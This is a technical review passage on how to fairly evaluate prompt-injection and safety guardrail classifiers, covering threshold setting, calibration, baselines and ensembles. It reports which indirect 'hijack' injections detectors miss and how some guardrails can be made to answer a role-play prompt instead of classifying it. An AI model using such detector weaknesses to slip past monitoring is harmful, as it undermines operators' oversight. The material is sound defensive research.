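To set a detector to a false-positive rate of 1% using 5,000 benign items, an evaluator sorts the items by score and puts the threshold just below the 50th highest score. Doing this for every detector removes the advantage of a default threshold that flags more items. The threshold may need to be very close to 1. Jacob and colleagues found that PromptGuard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, still flagged 1.8% of benign items at a threshold of 0.999, and getting close to 1% took a threshold of 0.99988.

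Sometimes no threshold gives the desired false-positive rate. If 2% of benign items share a detector's highest score, any threshold flags all of them or none, so the rate cannot fall between 0 and 2%. Jacob and colleagues could not get the first version of ProtectAI's detector down to 0.1% without setting the threshold so high that it flagged nothing, and they recorded its recall at that rate as zero.

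The chosen false positive rate can also change which detector scores higher. InjecGuard finds more attacks than PromptGuard at 1%, fewer at 0.1% (6.6% against 9.4%) and more again at 0.05% (4.3% against 1.5%). These reversals could be due to chance. The evaluation set has about 24,000 items, only some of them benign, so the threshold depends on fewer than 24 false positives at 0.1% and fewer than 12 at 0.05%. Evaluators should report recall at several rates and avoid rates that depend on a handful of benign items.

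Jacob and colleagues set all these thresholds on the test split and write that they should have used validation data instead. Every detector had the same advantage, so the ranking is reasonably fair. Choosing one number from thousands of benign scores also leaves little room for overfitting. The larger problem is that an operator has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic, and the false-positive rate on new text may be far from the target.

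### Gate's two comparisons

To evaluate Gate, Goehausen and Sousa choose one threshold for all 16 datasets. Among the thresholds that flag at most 1% of benign items overall, they take the one with the highest F1. Using a single threshold prevents them from picking the most flattering one for each dataset. However, they contradict themselves about which data they used to choose it. In one place they say they searched the same cross-validation predictions that produce the headline results, and in another they say they used separate validation data. If the first account is right, the headline false-positive rate of 1.0% reflects the limit they set and is little evidence of the rate on new text.

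When Gate's threshold is reset on each dataset to match a rival's published false-positive rate, the ranking on ilion-bench reverses. Gate's F1 there is 74.6% at the single threshold, below Lakera Guard's 80.9%, but rises to 83.9% after matching. However, Lakera's published false-positive rate on that dataset is 29.5%, which few operators would accept.

Goehausen and Sousa choose each matched threshold on the same items they then use to score Gate. They acknowledge this flaw, which they call double-dipping, and expect it to overstate F1 slightly. Only Gate benefits, because the rival's score comes from a fixed setting. The match is also imprecise on small datasets. Lakera's false-positive rate on deepset is 0.7%, or about three of the 399 benign prompts. A threshold that allows three false positives there could have a true false-positive rate from about 0.2% to 2.2%. Choosing the threshold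 on half of the items, scoring Gate on the other half and then swapping the halves would remove the double-dipping, but not the imprecision.

The choice of which results to show may matter more. For rivals other than Lakera, the main table includes a matched comparison only where resetting the threshold improves Gate's score, according to its notes. Gate is compared with Lakera on seven datasets, but their false-positive rates are truly matched only on deepset and ilion-bench. For three others, Lakera has no published false-positive rate, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's to 1%. The remaining two contain only benign text, so matching the false-positive rates would leave nothing to compare.

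### A threshold carried over to new text

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how detectors perform when an operator sets a threshold on one kind of text and keeps it for others. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of deepset's 399 benign prompts, then applied it unchanged to jailbreaks, NotInject's harmless prompts containing trigger words, and indirect injections in BIPIA's emails and tables. One group of 150 indirect injections, called hijacks, contained instructions for the model to do something harmless but unauthorised, such as translating its answer or writing it in code.

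| | ProtectAI, version 2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Benign BIPIA documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Hijacks missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Hijacks missed after resetting to 1% FPR on BIPIA | 99.3% | 96.0% | 100% |

On BIPIA, ProtectAI's detector flags almost 40% of benign documents at a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate. It ties with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model (86 million parameters, compared with 22 million for the smaller one) on missed hijacks, but flags nearly three times as many benign documents. Resetting the thresholds on BIPIA's own benign documents fixes the false alarms but leaves all three detectors almost useless against hijacks.

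On hijacks, ProtectAI's detector has a ROC AUC of 0.42, which means that a random benign document scores higher than a random attack more often than not. Moving the threshold cannot fix this because it doesn't change how the detector ranks documents. The result is consistent with ProtectAI's low recall on indirect injection in Fomin's test, but both studies used BIPIA, so they are not fully independent.

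Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, as a judge. It missed 80.5% of hijacks at its carried-over threshold but had an AUC of 0.909, so Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. The threshold was stricter than intended, since the judge flagged just 0.1% of benign documents. But a high AUC doesn't guarantee good recall at a low false-positive rate, as PromptGuard's results on the PromptShield benchmark show. Measuring the judge's recall after resetting the threshold would show whether Biswas is right.

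### Confident misses

F1 counts every missed attack equally, whether the detector's score was just below the threshold or close to zero. The difference matters to an operator who sends borderline messages to a human reviewer or a slower model, because an attack scored near zero won't reach that second check.

Biswas measures this with severity, the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. Across the three detectors and all the kinds of attack, the share missed ranged from 1% to 97%, while severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. (Biswas left out one case with only four misses.)

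Much of that constancy comes from the thresholds. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004, severity can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, usually well below the threshold, so they were mostly not near misses. But the severity figure adds little information when the threshold is so low.

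Severity also changes when the scores are rescaled, even if every verdict stays the same. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant *T* and converts back. With *T* = 2, a threshold of 0.028 becomes 0.145, and a missed attack's score rises from 0.005 to 0.066. The detector still misses the same attacks, but the severity of that miss falls from 0.995 to 0.934.

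The usual purpose of such rescaling is calibration. A detector is calibrated if, among the items it scores at 0.8, about 80% really are attacks. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this by sorting *N* items into bins by score and averaging the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average score in bin } b-\text{share of attacks in bin } b\,\bigr|.$$

Here *n*_b is the number of items in bin *b*. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on injected scams and misinformation, Biswas found a calibration error of 0.062 over all items but 0.907 over the attacks alone. The second figure shows that attacks received low scores, which is a failure of detection. It doesn't establish the severe miscalibration that Biswas says the first figure hides. Attacks made up about 7% of those items, so a program that gave every item a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated,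 yet its attack-only error would be 0.93. Biswas's practical warning still holds, because a low calibration error over all items doesn't show that a detector gives attacks high scores.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. Temperature scaling roughly halved the calibration error of Shire and Kim's DeBERTa model, from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model flagged as many hard-benign prompts as before. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which never moves a score across 0.5. It also preserves the order of the scores, so recall at a matched false-positive rate stays the same.

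### Guardrails that return only a verdict

Some guardrails that appear to return only a verdict also compute a usable score. Shire and Kim treated Prompt Guard 2 as verdict-only, but Biswas read a probability from it. For the language-model judge, Biswas compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an Alibaba guardrail whose first token is a risk category, with that token's probability as the score. An evaluator who can run the model can usually get such a score, but a commercial service may not provide it.

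If a guardrail returns only a verdict and no score is available, the evaluator can measure its false-positive rate, set the other detectors to the same rate and compare recall. The same approach works for an ensemble with a fixed verdict. Matching is unnecessary if one guardrail has both higher recall and a lower false-positive rate. If each of two verdict-only guardrails is better on one measure, F1 can still rank them, but the ranking depends on the share of attacks in the test set.

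A guardrail with several modes has several operating points, and the evaluator should report all of them. In the *YuFeng-XGuard* evaluation, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng model had an F1 of 71.1 on ToxicChat at a threshold of 0.5. Qwen3Guard-8B had 63.7 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode, so the choice of mode determines which guardrail scores higher. On Aegis, YuFeng scored 89.6, higher than Qwen3Guard in either mode (88.7 and 81.8).

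Two settings are also enough to estimate performance at any false-positive rate between them. If a program picks one of the two at random for each message, its expected recall and false-positive rate are weighted averages of the two settings' rates. With the judge prompts Fomin tested, for example, a program could use the prompt with examples for 30% of messages and the one that names indirect injection for the other 70%. It would flag 1.4% of benign items and find 30% of the injections. The plain prompt also flags 1.4% of benign items but finds only 11% of the injections.

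## What is a fair baseline for a new classifier?

Comparing two detectors at the same false-positive rate is fairer, but beating a weak detector still proves little. A developer needs several baselines, each testing a different simple explanation for a high score. These range from a program that flags everything to existing guardrails retrained on the new system's data.

### The ladder of baselines

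The F1 scores below are for the main test split of Shire and Kim's PIDS-Bench. Of the split's 3,918 items, 2,070 are injections, so a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.691.

| Baseline | F1 on PIDS-Bench | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.691 | The share of attacks alone explains the score |
| Keyword rules | 0.067 | A short list of stock phrases would do the job |
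| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.966 | Vocabulary is enough |
| Small fine-tuned encoder (DistilBERT) | 0.983 | A cheap standard model would do as well |
| Released detector as shipped (ProtectAI, version 2) | 0.904 | An operator could install something equally good today |
| The same detector, fine-tuned on the new system's data | Not tested | The gain comes from the training data, not the design |

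Some released guardrails score below the first row, including Llama Guard 3-1B (0.569) and Prompt Guard 2 (0.539) on PIDS-Bench. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 935 of which a guardrail should refuse. Flagging every prompt would be right 64.7% of the time, and seven of the ten guardrails were less accurate than that. Young's chart marks chance at 50%, and five of those seven score above it. These seven guardrails may still be more useful than a program that blocks every message, since Llama Guard 3-8B, for example, passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts.

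Shire and Kim wrote keyword rules to match override phrases, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play openings and signs of encoding. They finalized the rules before seeing any results. If the rules had scored well, an operator could have blocked most of these attacks with a few lines of code.

### What word counts reveal about a test set

The word-counting classifier only adds up learned weights for words and word pairs, so it cannot represent who is giving instructions to whom, which is the difference between an injection and an ordinary request. Yet its F1 is 0.966, against 0.988 for the fine-tuned DeBERTa model. Flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.691. The word-counting classifier closes 89% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and DeBERTa closes 96%.

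A classifier can therefore almost pass this test using vocabulary alone. A score of 0.97 doesn't show whether a new detector has learned what makes a text an injection or just which words are common in the attack collections.

Among the words that Shire and Kim found were weighted most heavily towards a verdict of "injection", generic words such as "and", "the" and "you" ranked above "disregard" and "instructions". Attackers might say "you" more often than other people do, but "and" is no sign of an attack. The classifier more likely learned a dataset shortcut, since the attacks and the benign prompts come from different sources. The keyword rules also look only at words, but people chose those words based on their idea of an attack rather than the training data. The rules' F1 of 0.067 is consistent with the shortcut explanation.

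None of this shows that DeBERTa relies on the same words. F1 makes the two classifiers look closer in performance than they are. Their published scores imply about 144 errors for the word-count classifier and 49 for DeBERTa. If only 1% of the items were attacks and both classifiers kept their error rates, F1 would be about 0.28 for the word-count classifier and 0.61 for DeBERTa.

So a high score from a word-count baseline is a reason to doubt the test set, and it doesn't prove that the simple model is good enough. It can help to report the new detector's results separately on the items the baseline gets wrong. Someone should check the labels of those items first, because wrong labels will be more common among them.

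### LeanGuard: a small encoder against reasoning guardrails

Some recent guardrails write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them slow. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether the reasoning helps, with one of these guardrails, GuardReasoner, as the main comparison. GuardReasoner's public training corpus has 127,465 examples, each with labels and a written chain of reasoning. Na trained a small model on this corpus using only the labels.

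That model, LeanGuard, is a version of ModernBERT-large, a 395-million-parameter encoder that reads the whole text at once and doesn't generate any. Its three outputs predict whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Na tested it on 13 public datasets, averaged the F1 scores within each task, weighted by dataset size, and then took the unweighted average of the three task scores.

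| Model | Parameters | Writes reasoning first | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 395 million | No | 82.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained by Na | 1.24 billion | No | 81.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained by Na | 1.24 billion | Yes | 81.35 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 1.24 billion | Yes | 82.05 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 3 billion | Yes | 82.50 |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because those models differ only in whether they learned to write the reasoning. Learning to write it made no measurable difference, perhaps because the verdict rarely depends on the exact reasoning written. When Na had the reasoning model write its reasoning again, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs.

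LeanGuard's 0.85-point lead over GuardReasoner-1B is probably real on these datasets, since its three training runs had a standard deviation of 0.26. But ModernBERT also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so Na doesn't attribute the lead to leaving out the reasoning and claims only that a small encoder is sufficient.

The difference is much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guardrail caught 10.1%. The reasoning guardrail's score was the probability of its verdict token. After the model has generated its reasoning, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it is of little use for ranking items. A different way of extracting a score might improve the result. LeanGuard itself misses more than half of the harmful items at this rate, despite an average F1 of 82.9.

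Some of Na's other claims go beyond what the experiments support. Na concludes that reasoning adds nothing at 3 billion parameters either, but the comparison doesn't include a 3-billion-parameter model trained without reasoning. Na also corrupted 30% of the training labels and found that LeanGuard still scored 80.56. This is good evidence that LeanGuard tolerates bad labels, but Na didn't train a reasoning guardrail on the corrupted labels, so the result doesn't show that reasoning guardrails tolerate them less well.

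The claimed hundredfold reduction in computation holds only if the reasoning model processes the whole input again for every token it writes. Guardrail software normally stores and reuses the results of that processing, so the reduction is smaller. LeanGuard should still be much faster, because the reasoning model has to write around a hundred tokens one after another. The result may not carry over to injections buried in long documents, because most of the test texts are short or have the decisive part near the start, and the tests cover harmful content and refusals.

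Even with these limits, the study makes a strong case that anyone proposing a large guardrail should first train a small encoder on the same labels. This doesn't take much data, since LeanGuard scored 81.43 with a quarter of the corpus. If the large model can't beat the encoder, either its design adds nothing or the benchmarks are too easy to show what it adds.

### Handicapping a rival

A released guardrail can lose for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as being built for a different task. Llama Guard detects harmful content, so a message that overrides an operator's instructions to get a poem about pirates is safe by its rules. Its F1 of 0.569 on PIDS-Bench reflects this mismatch. Fomin broke recall down by attack type, which shows differences that a single pooled score would hide. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but 27.4% of indirect injections, while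 Fomin's probe caught 69.7% and 66.7%. ProtectAI's injection detector caught none of the harmful requests.

Shire and Kim rightly describe Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard as broad safety models and compare them only with each other. Their scores are a reason not to rely on either model alone to stop injections, but outperforming them is poor evidence that a new injection detector is well designed.

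A baseline classifier may also be unable to accept the test input. Llama Guard's format requires strictly alternating user and assistant messages and has no place for a tool's output. Fomin left the cells for tool-call attacks blank for Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which is fairer than recording zeros, but then counted these attacks as covered only by the probe. For the language-model judge in the same study, Fomin rewrote the tool information as ordinary text. Prompt Guard 2 already takes conversations as plain text with role labels, so the same conversion would probably have worked for it. A score on converted text, with a note about the conversion, would be more informative than a blank.

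Sometimes using the same input format for every classifier puts all the competitors at a disadvantage. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) introduces a small guardrail for Russian and English and compares it with 34 others. In its tests of chatbot replies, each guardrail sees only the reply, presented as if a user had typed it. A reply such as "Yes, that will work" can be harmless or not depending on the question, so this format hurts guardrails built to read both the question and the reply.

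Guardrails that read their policy as part of the input raise another problem, because the evaluator has to choose the policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* tests Google's ShieldGemma with the policy from ShieldGemma's own paper, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard with the annotation standards Alibaba wrote for YuFeng's training data. Alibaba did this for consistency, so YuFeng and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard applied similar rules. But YuFeng had learned those rules from millions of examples, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard received them only in the prompt.

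The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng model averages 82.8 F1 over ten prompt benchmarks, 5.6 points more than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (77.2). Most of that lead comes from two benchmarks. One tests over-blocking, where YuFeng scored 41.9 and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard scored 5.8. The other is S-Eval, which supplied YuFeng's risk categories and a key part of its training data. On the remaining eight, the average lead is 1.5 points. An overly broad policy could explain GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's low score on the over-blocking test, and rerunning the model with OpenAI's recommended policy text would check this.

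The prompt can affect a guardrail's accuracy even when its policy is fixed. Young ran five guardrails with seven prompt templates each. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point, but ShieldGemma-2B scored 63.2% with its own template, 48.6% with a minimal generic one and 69.3% with one written for Prompt Guard. An evaluator who writes a quick generic prompt for every rival could therefore lower one rival's score by about 15 points while barely changing another's.

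The choice of threshold can also bias a comparison. YuFeng's developers used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, but tested Qwen3Guard only in its two built-in modes. If they picked 0.8 after seeing results on these benchmarks, YuFeng benefited from tuning that Qwen3Guard didn't get. Thresholds rarely explain the whole gap between two classifiers, though. On PIDS-Bench, tuning the threshold closed only about 30% of the F1 gap between ProtectAI's detector and DeBERTa. ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is 0.974 for ProtectAI's detector and 0.994 for the word-counting classifier.

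### Replies without a verdict

A guardrail that writes its verdict as text can also lose points when a program fails to recognise the verdict. Young interpreted the replies using rules that checked first for formats such as "Safety: Unsafe" and then for keywords. In the test of prompt templates, these rules found no verdict in between 13% and 21% of the replies from NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail.

Some replies had no verdict because the guardrail answered the prompt instead of classifying it. When given a message to classify that proposed a role-play about a store's returns policy, Nemotron replied as the customer service agent, requesting the order number. Young found such replies in 13.6% of Nemotron's output and 11.1% of the output of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. Young identified them with an automatic check for long, conversational replies and confirmed a sample by hand.

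Young regards this as a new kind of jailbreak that turns a guardrail into a source of harmful content. That would be true if an application showed users the guardrail's output, but most applications would read only the verdict and discard the rest. For them, the practical problem is that the guardrail doesn't return a verdict.

How an evaluator scores these replies can change the result completely. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B was wrong on 50.1% of the harmful prompts, yet it passed only 12.5% of them as safe. On harmless prompts it was wrong on 34.3% but refused only 25.7%. The remaining errors are presumably replies without a readable verdict, about 27% of the total. On that assumption, the same replies give three different scores:

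| Treatment of a reply without a verdict | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the message | 49.9% | 25.7% | 0.61 |
| Leave it out of the score | 80.0% | 28.1% | 0.79 |
| Block the message | 87.5% | 34.3% | 0.85 |

Flagging everything would score 0.79 here. Young counted replies without a usable verdict as errors for harmful and harmless prompts alike, but a real gate must either pass or block each prompt. Oblakov and colleagues graded each model only on the items for which it gave a usable verdict, which inflates the score of a guardrail that fails to give one on difficult prompts. It is better to decide whether the gate would pass or block these prompts, score the replies that way, and report the share without a verdict. If that share is large, the evaluator should check the prompt format before blaming the guardrail.

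### Copying a published score or rerunning the rival

Copying a score from a rival classifier's own paper takes little work and avoids the risk of setting the rival up badly. The score shows what the rival's developers achieved under their own conditions. Copying is sometimes the only option, because researchers can't always test the rival themselves. Young, for example, left out commercial services because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

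A copied score is comparable only if the test items, the treatment of unreadable replies and the way of averaging F1 are all the same. Na's table of individual benchmarks takes its figures for WildGuard and GuardReasoner-3B from the GuardReasoner paper and warns that the protocols may differ slightly. LeanGuard's lead over GuardReasoner-3B is 0.4 points, so a slight difference could erase it. (Na also describes scoring the 3-billion-parameter model directly, which leaves the origin of its 82.50 unclear.)

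Even one team's software can produce larger differences than that. Oblakov and colleagues ran their own guardrail through two evaluation programs. The F1 scores were 0.853 and 0.852 on disguised requests, but 0.756 and 0.671 on chatbot replies. Only 6.5% of the 945 replies were harmful, so 15 extra false positives and one extra miss were enough to lower the second score by 8.5 points.

Rerunning every rival on the same items shows how the systems compare under the same conditions. Oblakov and colleagues did this for all 35 guardrails, using each maker's prompt format, settings and rules for reading the verdict. They acknowledge that an unexpectedly low score might reflect a mistake in a rival's setup. To check for such mistakes before testing a rival on new data, the evaluator can rerun it on a benchmark from its own paper and compare the result with the published score. If the result is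 several points too low, something in the setup is probably wrong.

### Testing as shipped or after equal tuning

An operator choosing a guardrail needs to know how each one performs as shipped, while a researcher testing whether a new design is better needs to compare it with classifiers trained on the same data and with the same effort. Developers often run only the as-shipped comparison and then draw conclusions about the design from it.

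PIDS-Bench shows how misleading that can be. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa model beats ProtectAI's detector there by eight points of F1. Shire and Kim started from DeBERTa-v3-base, and according to Fomin, so did ProtectAI. The gap must therefore come from the training rather than the architecture, and the obvious difference is that Shire and Kim's model saw 27,093 examples from the benchmark's own sources. If a new architecture beat ProtectAI's detector by the same margin, the whole lead might come from such data.

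A system has a similar advantage on test sets written by its own developers. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third of 35 on a combined score over 19 groups of benchmarks, but its developers wrote three of those groups and used them during development. They report that it ranks fifth when those three groups are excluded.

For a guardrail built on a language model, a useful extra baseline is the same model before guardrail training. Oblakov and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-0.6B a guard prompt, and it missed 87% of the harmful requests in Aegis 2.0. Their finished guardrail missed 20.6%. They point out that the prompt and scoring setup also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it makes it unlikely that the base model could have worked as a guardrail with just a simple prompt.

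Equal tuning is hard to achieve even when a researcher tries. Na trained every model on the same corpus, but retrained all of LeanGuard's weights and only a small fraction of the weights in the larger Llama models. Comparing the two Llama models with each other is still fair because both were tuned the same way. LeanGuard's 1.5-point lead over the Llama model without reasoning is less reliable, because full retraining might have raised the Llama model's score.

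Retraining can also make a competing classifier worse at its original task, so the results table should list the retrained and released versions separately. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial classifier whose weights are private. In that case, the most an evaluator can do is test both systems on data that resembles neither one's training set. Fine-tuned single models are also an important baseline when the new system is a router that sends each message to one of several classifiers.

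## How can a single guardrail be compared fairly with an ensemble?

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several classifiers. It usually has more training data and uses more computation than a single guardrail, and it often has a different false-positive rate. A fair comparison removes those differences or at least reports them. It also compares the ensemble with its own best member and with a single model trained on all of the ensemble's training data. The choice of baseline can decide the result. RouteGuard, an ensemble from 2026, leads one guardrail by 11 points of F1 as shipped, but by 0.2 points after both are trained on the same data.

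### How the combination rules work

| Rule | How it reaches a verdict | Models run per message |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | Blocks if at least one classifier flags the message | All |
| Majority vote | Blocks if more than half of the classifiers flag it | All |
| Trained combiner | Feeds the classifiers' scores to a further model, often a logistic regression, that learned from labelled examples how to weigh them | All, plus the combiner |
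| Cascade | Lets a cheap classifier decide when it is confident, and otherwise passes the message to a stronger one | One or more |
| Router | Has a separate model read the message and pick the classifier or classifiers that will judge it | The router and those it picks |

Suppose three detectors each have a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and their errors are independent. Under the any-flag rule, an attack gets through only if all three miss it, so recall is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. A benign message gets through only if all three pass it, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.98³ = 0.059. A majority vote needs at least two flags, so its recall is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784, and the same formula with 0.02 gives a false-positive rate of 0.0012.

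| | Recall | FPR | F1 with 50% attacks | F1 with 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.700 | 0.020 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Any flag | 0.973 | 0.059 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Majority vote | 0.784 | 0.0012 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

Flagging an input whenever any detector in the ensemble flags it looks like the best rule by a wide margin on a balanced test set, but it does worse than a single detector when 1% of inputs are attacks.

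Neither F1 column shows which rule is better, because the false-positive rates differ by a factor of 50. To match them, an evaluator has to adjust the members' thresholds until each ensemble flags 2% of benign messages. This example assumes that each detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for attacks and benign text. Under any flag, each member must be stricter, with a false-positive rate of 0.67% and a recall of 0.54, and the ensemble catches 90% of attacks. Majority voting catches 96%, because it lets each member run at a looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of 8.4% and a recall of 0.88. Majority voting is therefore better at the same false-positive rate, although its recall in the table is 19 points lower.

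### What happens when the errors overlap

Real detectors don't make independent errors. Many learned from the same public datasets or started from the same language model. To see the effect, suppose that on 40% of messages the three detectors act as one and always agree, and that on the rest their errors are independent. The correlation between any two detectors' errors is then 0.4, and the gains shrink:

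| | Recall | FPR | F1 with 50% attacks | F1 with 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 0.864 | 0.043 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Majority vote | 0.750 | 0.0087 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

When 1% of inputs are attacks, overlapping errors reduce majority voting's lead over a single detector from 44 points to 19. Nearly all of that loss comes from false alarms, which become seven times as common when the detectors raise them together. Evaluators should therefore measure error overlap separately for attacks and for benign text.

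For three members, the effect of overlap on a vote follows from simple counting. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) gives the gain in accuracy over the best member as

$$G = 1 - B - 3D + 2F,$$

where *B* is the best member's accuracy, *D* is the share of items on which a given pair of members both fail, averaged over the three pairs, and *F* is the share on which all three fail. Applied to the attacks alone, *B* is recall. With independent errors, the example has *D* = 0.09 and *F* = 0.027, so *G* is 0.084. With the overlap, *D* rises to 0.174 and *F* to 0.136, and *G* falls to 0.050.

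The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also explains that a majority vote with correlated errors can do worse than its average member, though its error rate is never more than twice the average. For example, if three detectors each miss 30% of attacks, and every attack missed by any of them is missed by exactly two, the vote misses 45%.

Adding members doesn't remove the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a floor for a simple model in which a shared factor makes some items hard for every voter. If each voter has an error rate *m* and the correlation in the underlying difficulty is ρ, a majority vote of unlimited size still has an error rate of

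$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(m)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For detectors that miss 30% of attacks, with ρ = 0.4, the floor is 20%. Thousands of such detectors voting together would have a recall of about 0.80, and three independent ones already reach 0.78.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much overlap a real panel had. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is a different task from screening messages. Their errors had an average correlation φ of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

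$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} = 2.2.$$

The panel was 72.0% accurate on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two others, it was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate than its best member. By the same formula, three detectors with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes.

Choosing only strong members for an ensemble may increase the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models with shared characteristics. The paper measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Guardrails need a different measure, how often both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

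Agreement between verdicts is a poor substitute for that figure. Goehausen and Sousa report kappas of 0.45 to 0.56 between pairs of Gate's three classifier heads, and take this to confirm that the heads carry independent information. But kappa also depends on accuracy, because two good detectors agree whenever both are right. The three detectors in the example have fully independent errors, yet their kappa on a balanced test set is 0.50. More accurate detectors with equally independent errors would have a higher kappa, and poor detectors with overlapping errors could also have a kappa of 0.50.

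### Any flag and majority vote on real injections

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both rules with five detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 benign passages that an AI agent might read while browsing. The strongest detector was PromptArmor, which asks the language model GPT-4o whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. The counts and F1 scores below were calculated from the published rates.

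| | Attacks caught, of 991 | Benign passages flagged, of 2,707 | F1 with 50% attacks | F1 with 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor alone | 274 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Any of the five flags | 305 | 46 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Majority of the five | 58 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The any-flag ensemble caught 31 more attacks than PromptArmor and raised 43 more false alarms. The four extra detectors found little that PromptArmor hadn't found, so the detectors' misses overlapped heavily. Their separate false-alarm counts add up to exactly 46, the ensemble's total, so no two detectors flagged the same benign passage. This is the worst combination for an any-flag rule, because the extra detectors catch few new attacks while every false alarm they raise adds to the total.

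Majority voting failed for another reason. Two of the five detectors caught no attacks, so the ensemble could catch an attack only if the other three all flagged it. An evaluator who includes such detectors in a majority vote is testing a weak ensemble.

The gap in false alarms is wider for whole pages. Pages in the comments category averaged 6.7 passages, and one false alarm is enough to block a page. Assuming false alarms are independent, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the any-flag ensemble would wrongly block 15.5% of those pages, compared with 1.7% for PromptArmor alone.

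### Five unfair advantages and a control for each

| Advantage | Control |
|---|---|
| The ensemble flags more benign text | Set both systems to the same false-positive rate |
| The ensemble covers more kinds of harm | Score each kind separately, or use a rival built for all of them |
| Its members learned from more data | Train one model on all of that data |
| Someone chose its members or weights on the test set | Choose them on validation data |
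| It uses more computation | Report delay, memory and cost, and include a single model of similar cost |

A single guardrail and an ensemble should be compared at the same false-positive rate, measured for the ensemble as a whole. If an ensemble flags an input whenever any member does, three members with false-positive rates of 1% can have a combined rate of nearly 3%. As with single detectors, matching the rates can change the result. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which used only 150 benign queries, two models each caught about 83% of attacks at their default thresholds, but at a 1% false-positive rate one caught 87% and the other at least 96%.

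Suppose a test set has 500 injections, 500 toxic messages and 1,000 benign ones. An injection detector catches 90% of the injections and none of the toxic messages, while a toxicity detector catches 90% of the toxic messages and none of the injections. Each flags 2% of benign text. If the two are combined so that a flag from either counts, and both injections and toxic messages are labeled positive, the pair gets an F1 of 0.93 and the injection detector alone gets 0.61. Without the toxic messages, the injection detector scores 0.93 and the pair 0.91, because the toxicity detector now adds only false alarms. The pair covers more categories but isn't better at finding injections, so a fair comparison for it is another system that covers both.

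**Training data.** Because each member has its own training set, an ensemble may have learned from several times as many examples as a single guardrail. More of the test set may also have leaked into training. If one member trained on 20% of the test attacks and another on a different 20%, an ensemble that uses the any-flag rule benefits from overlap with 40% of them. Oblakov and colleagues mark in their results table which test sets overlap with their single guardrail's training data. Its recall on a Russian injection set is 99.9%, and at least 27.1% of that set overlaps. Evaluators should report overlap for ensembles too, calculated over all the members together.

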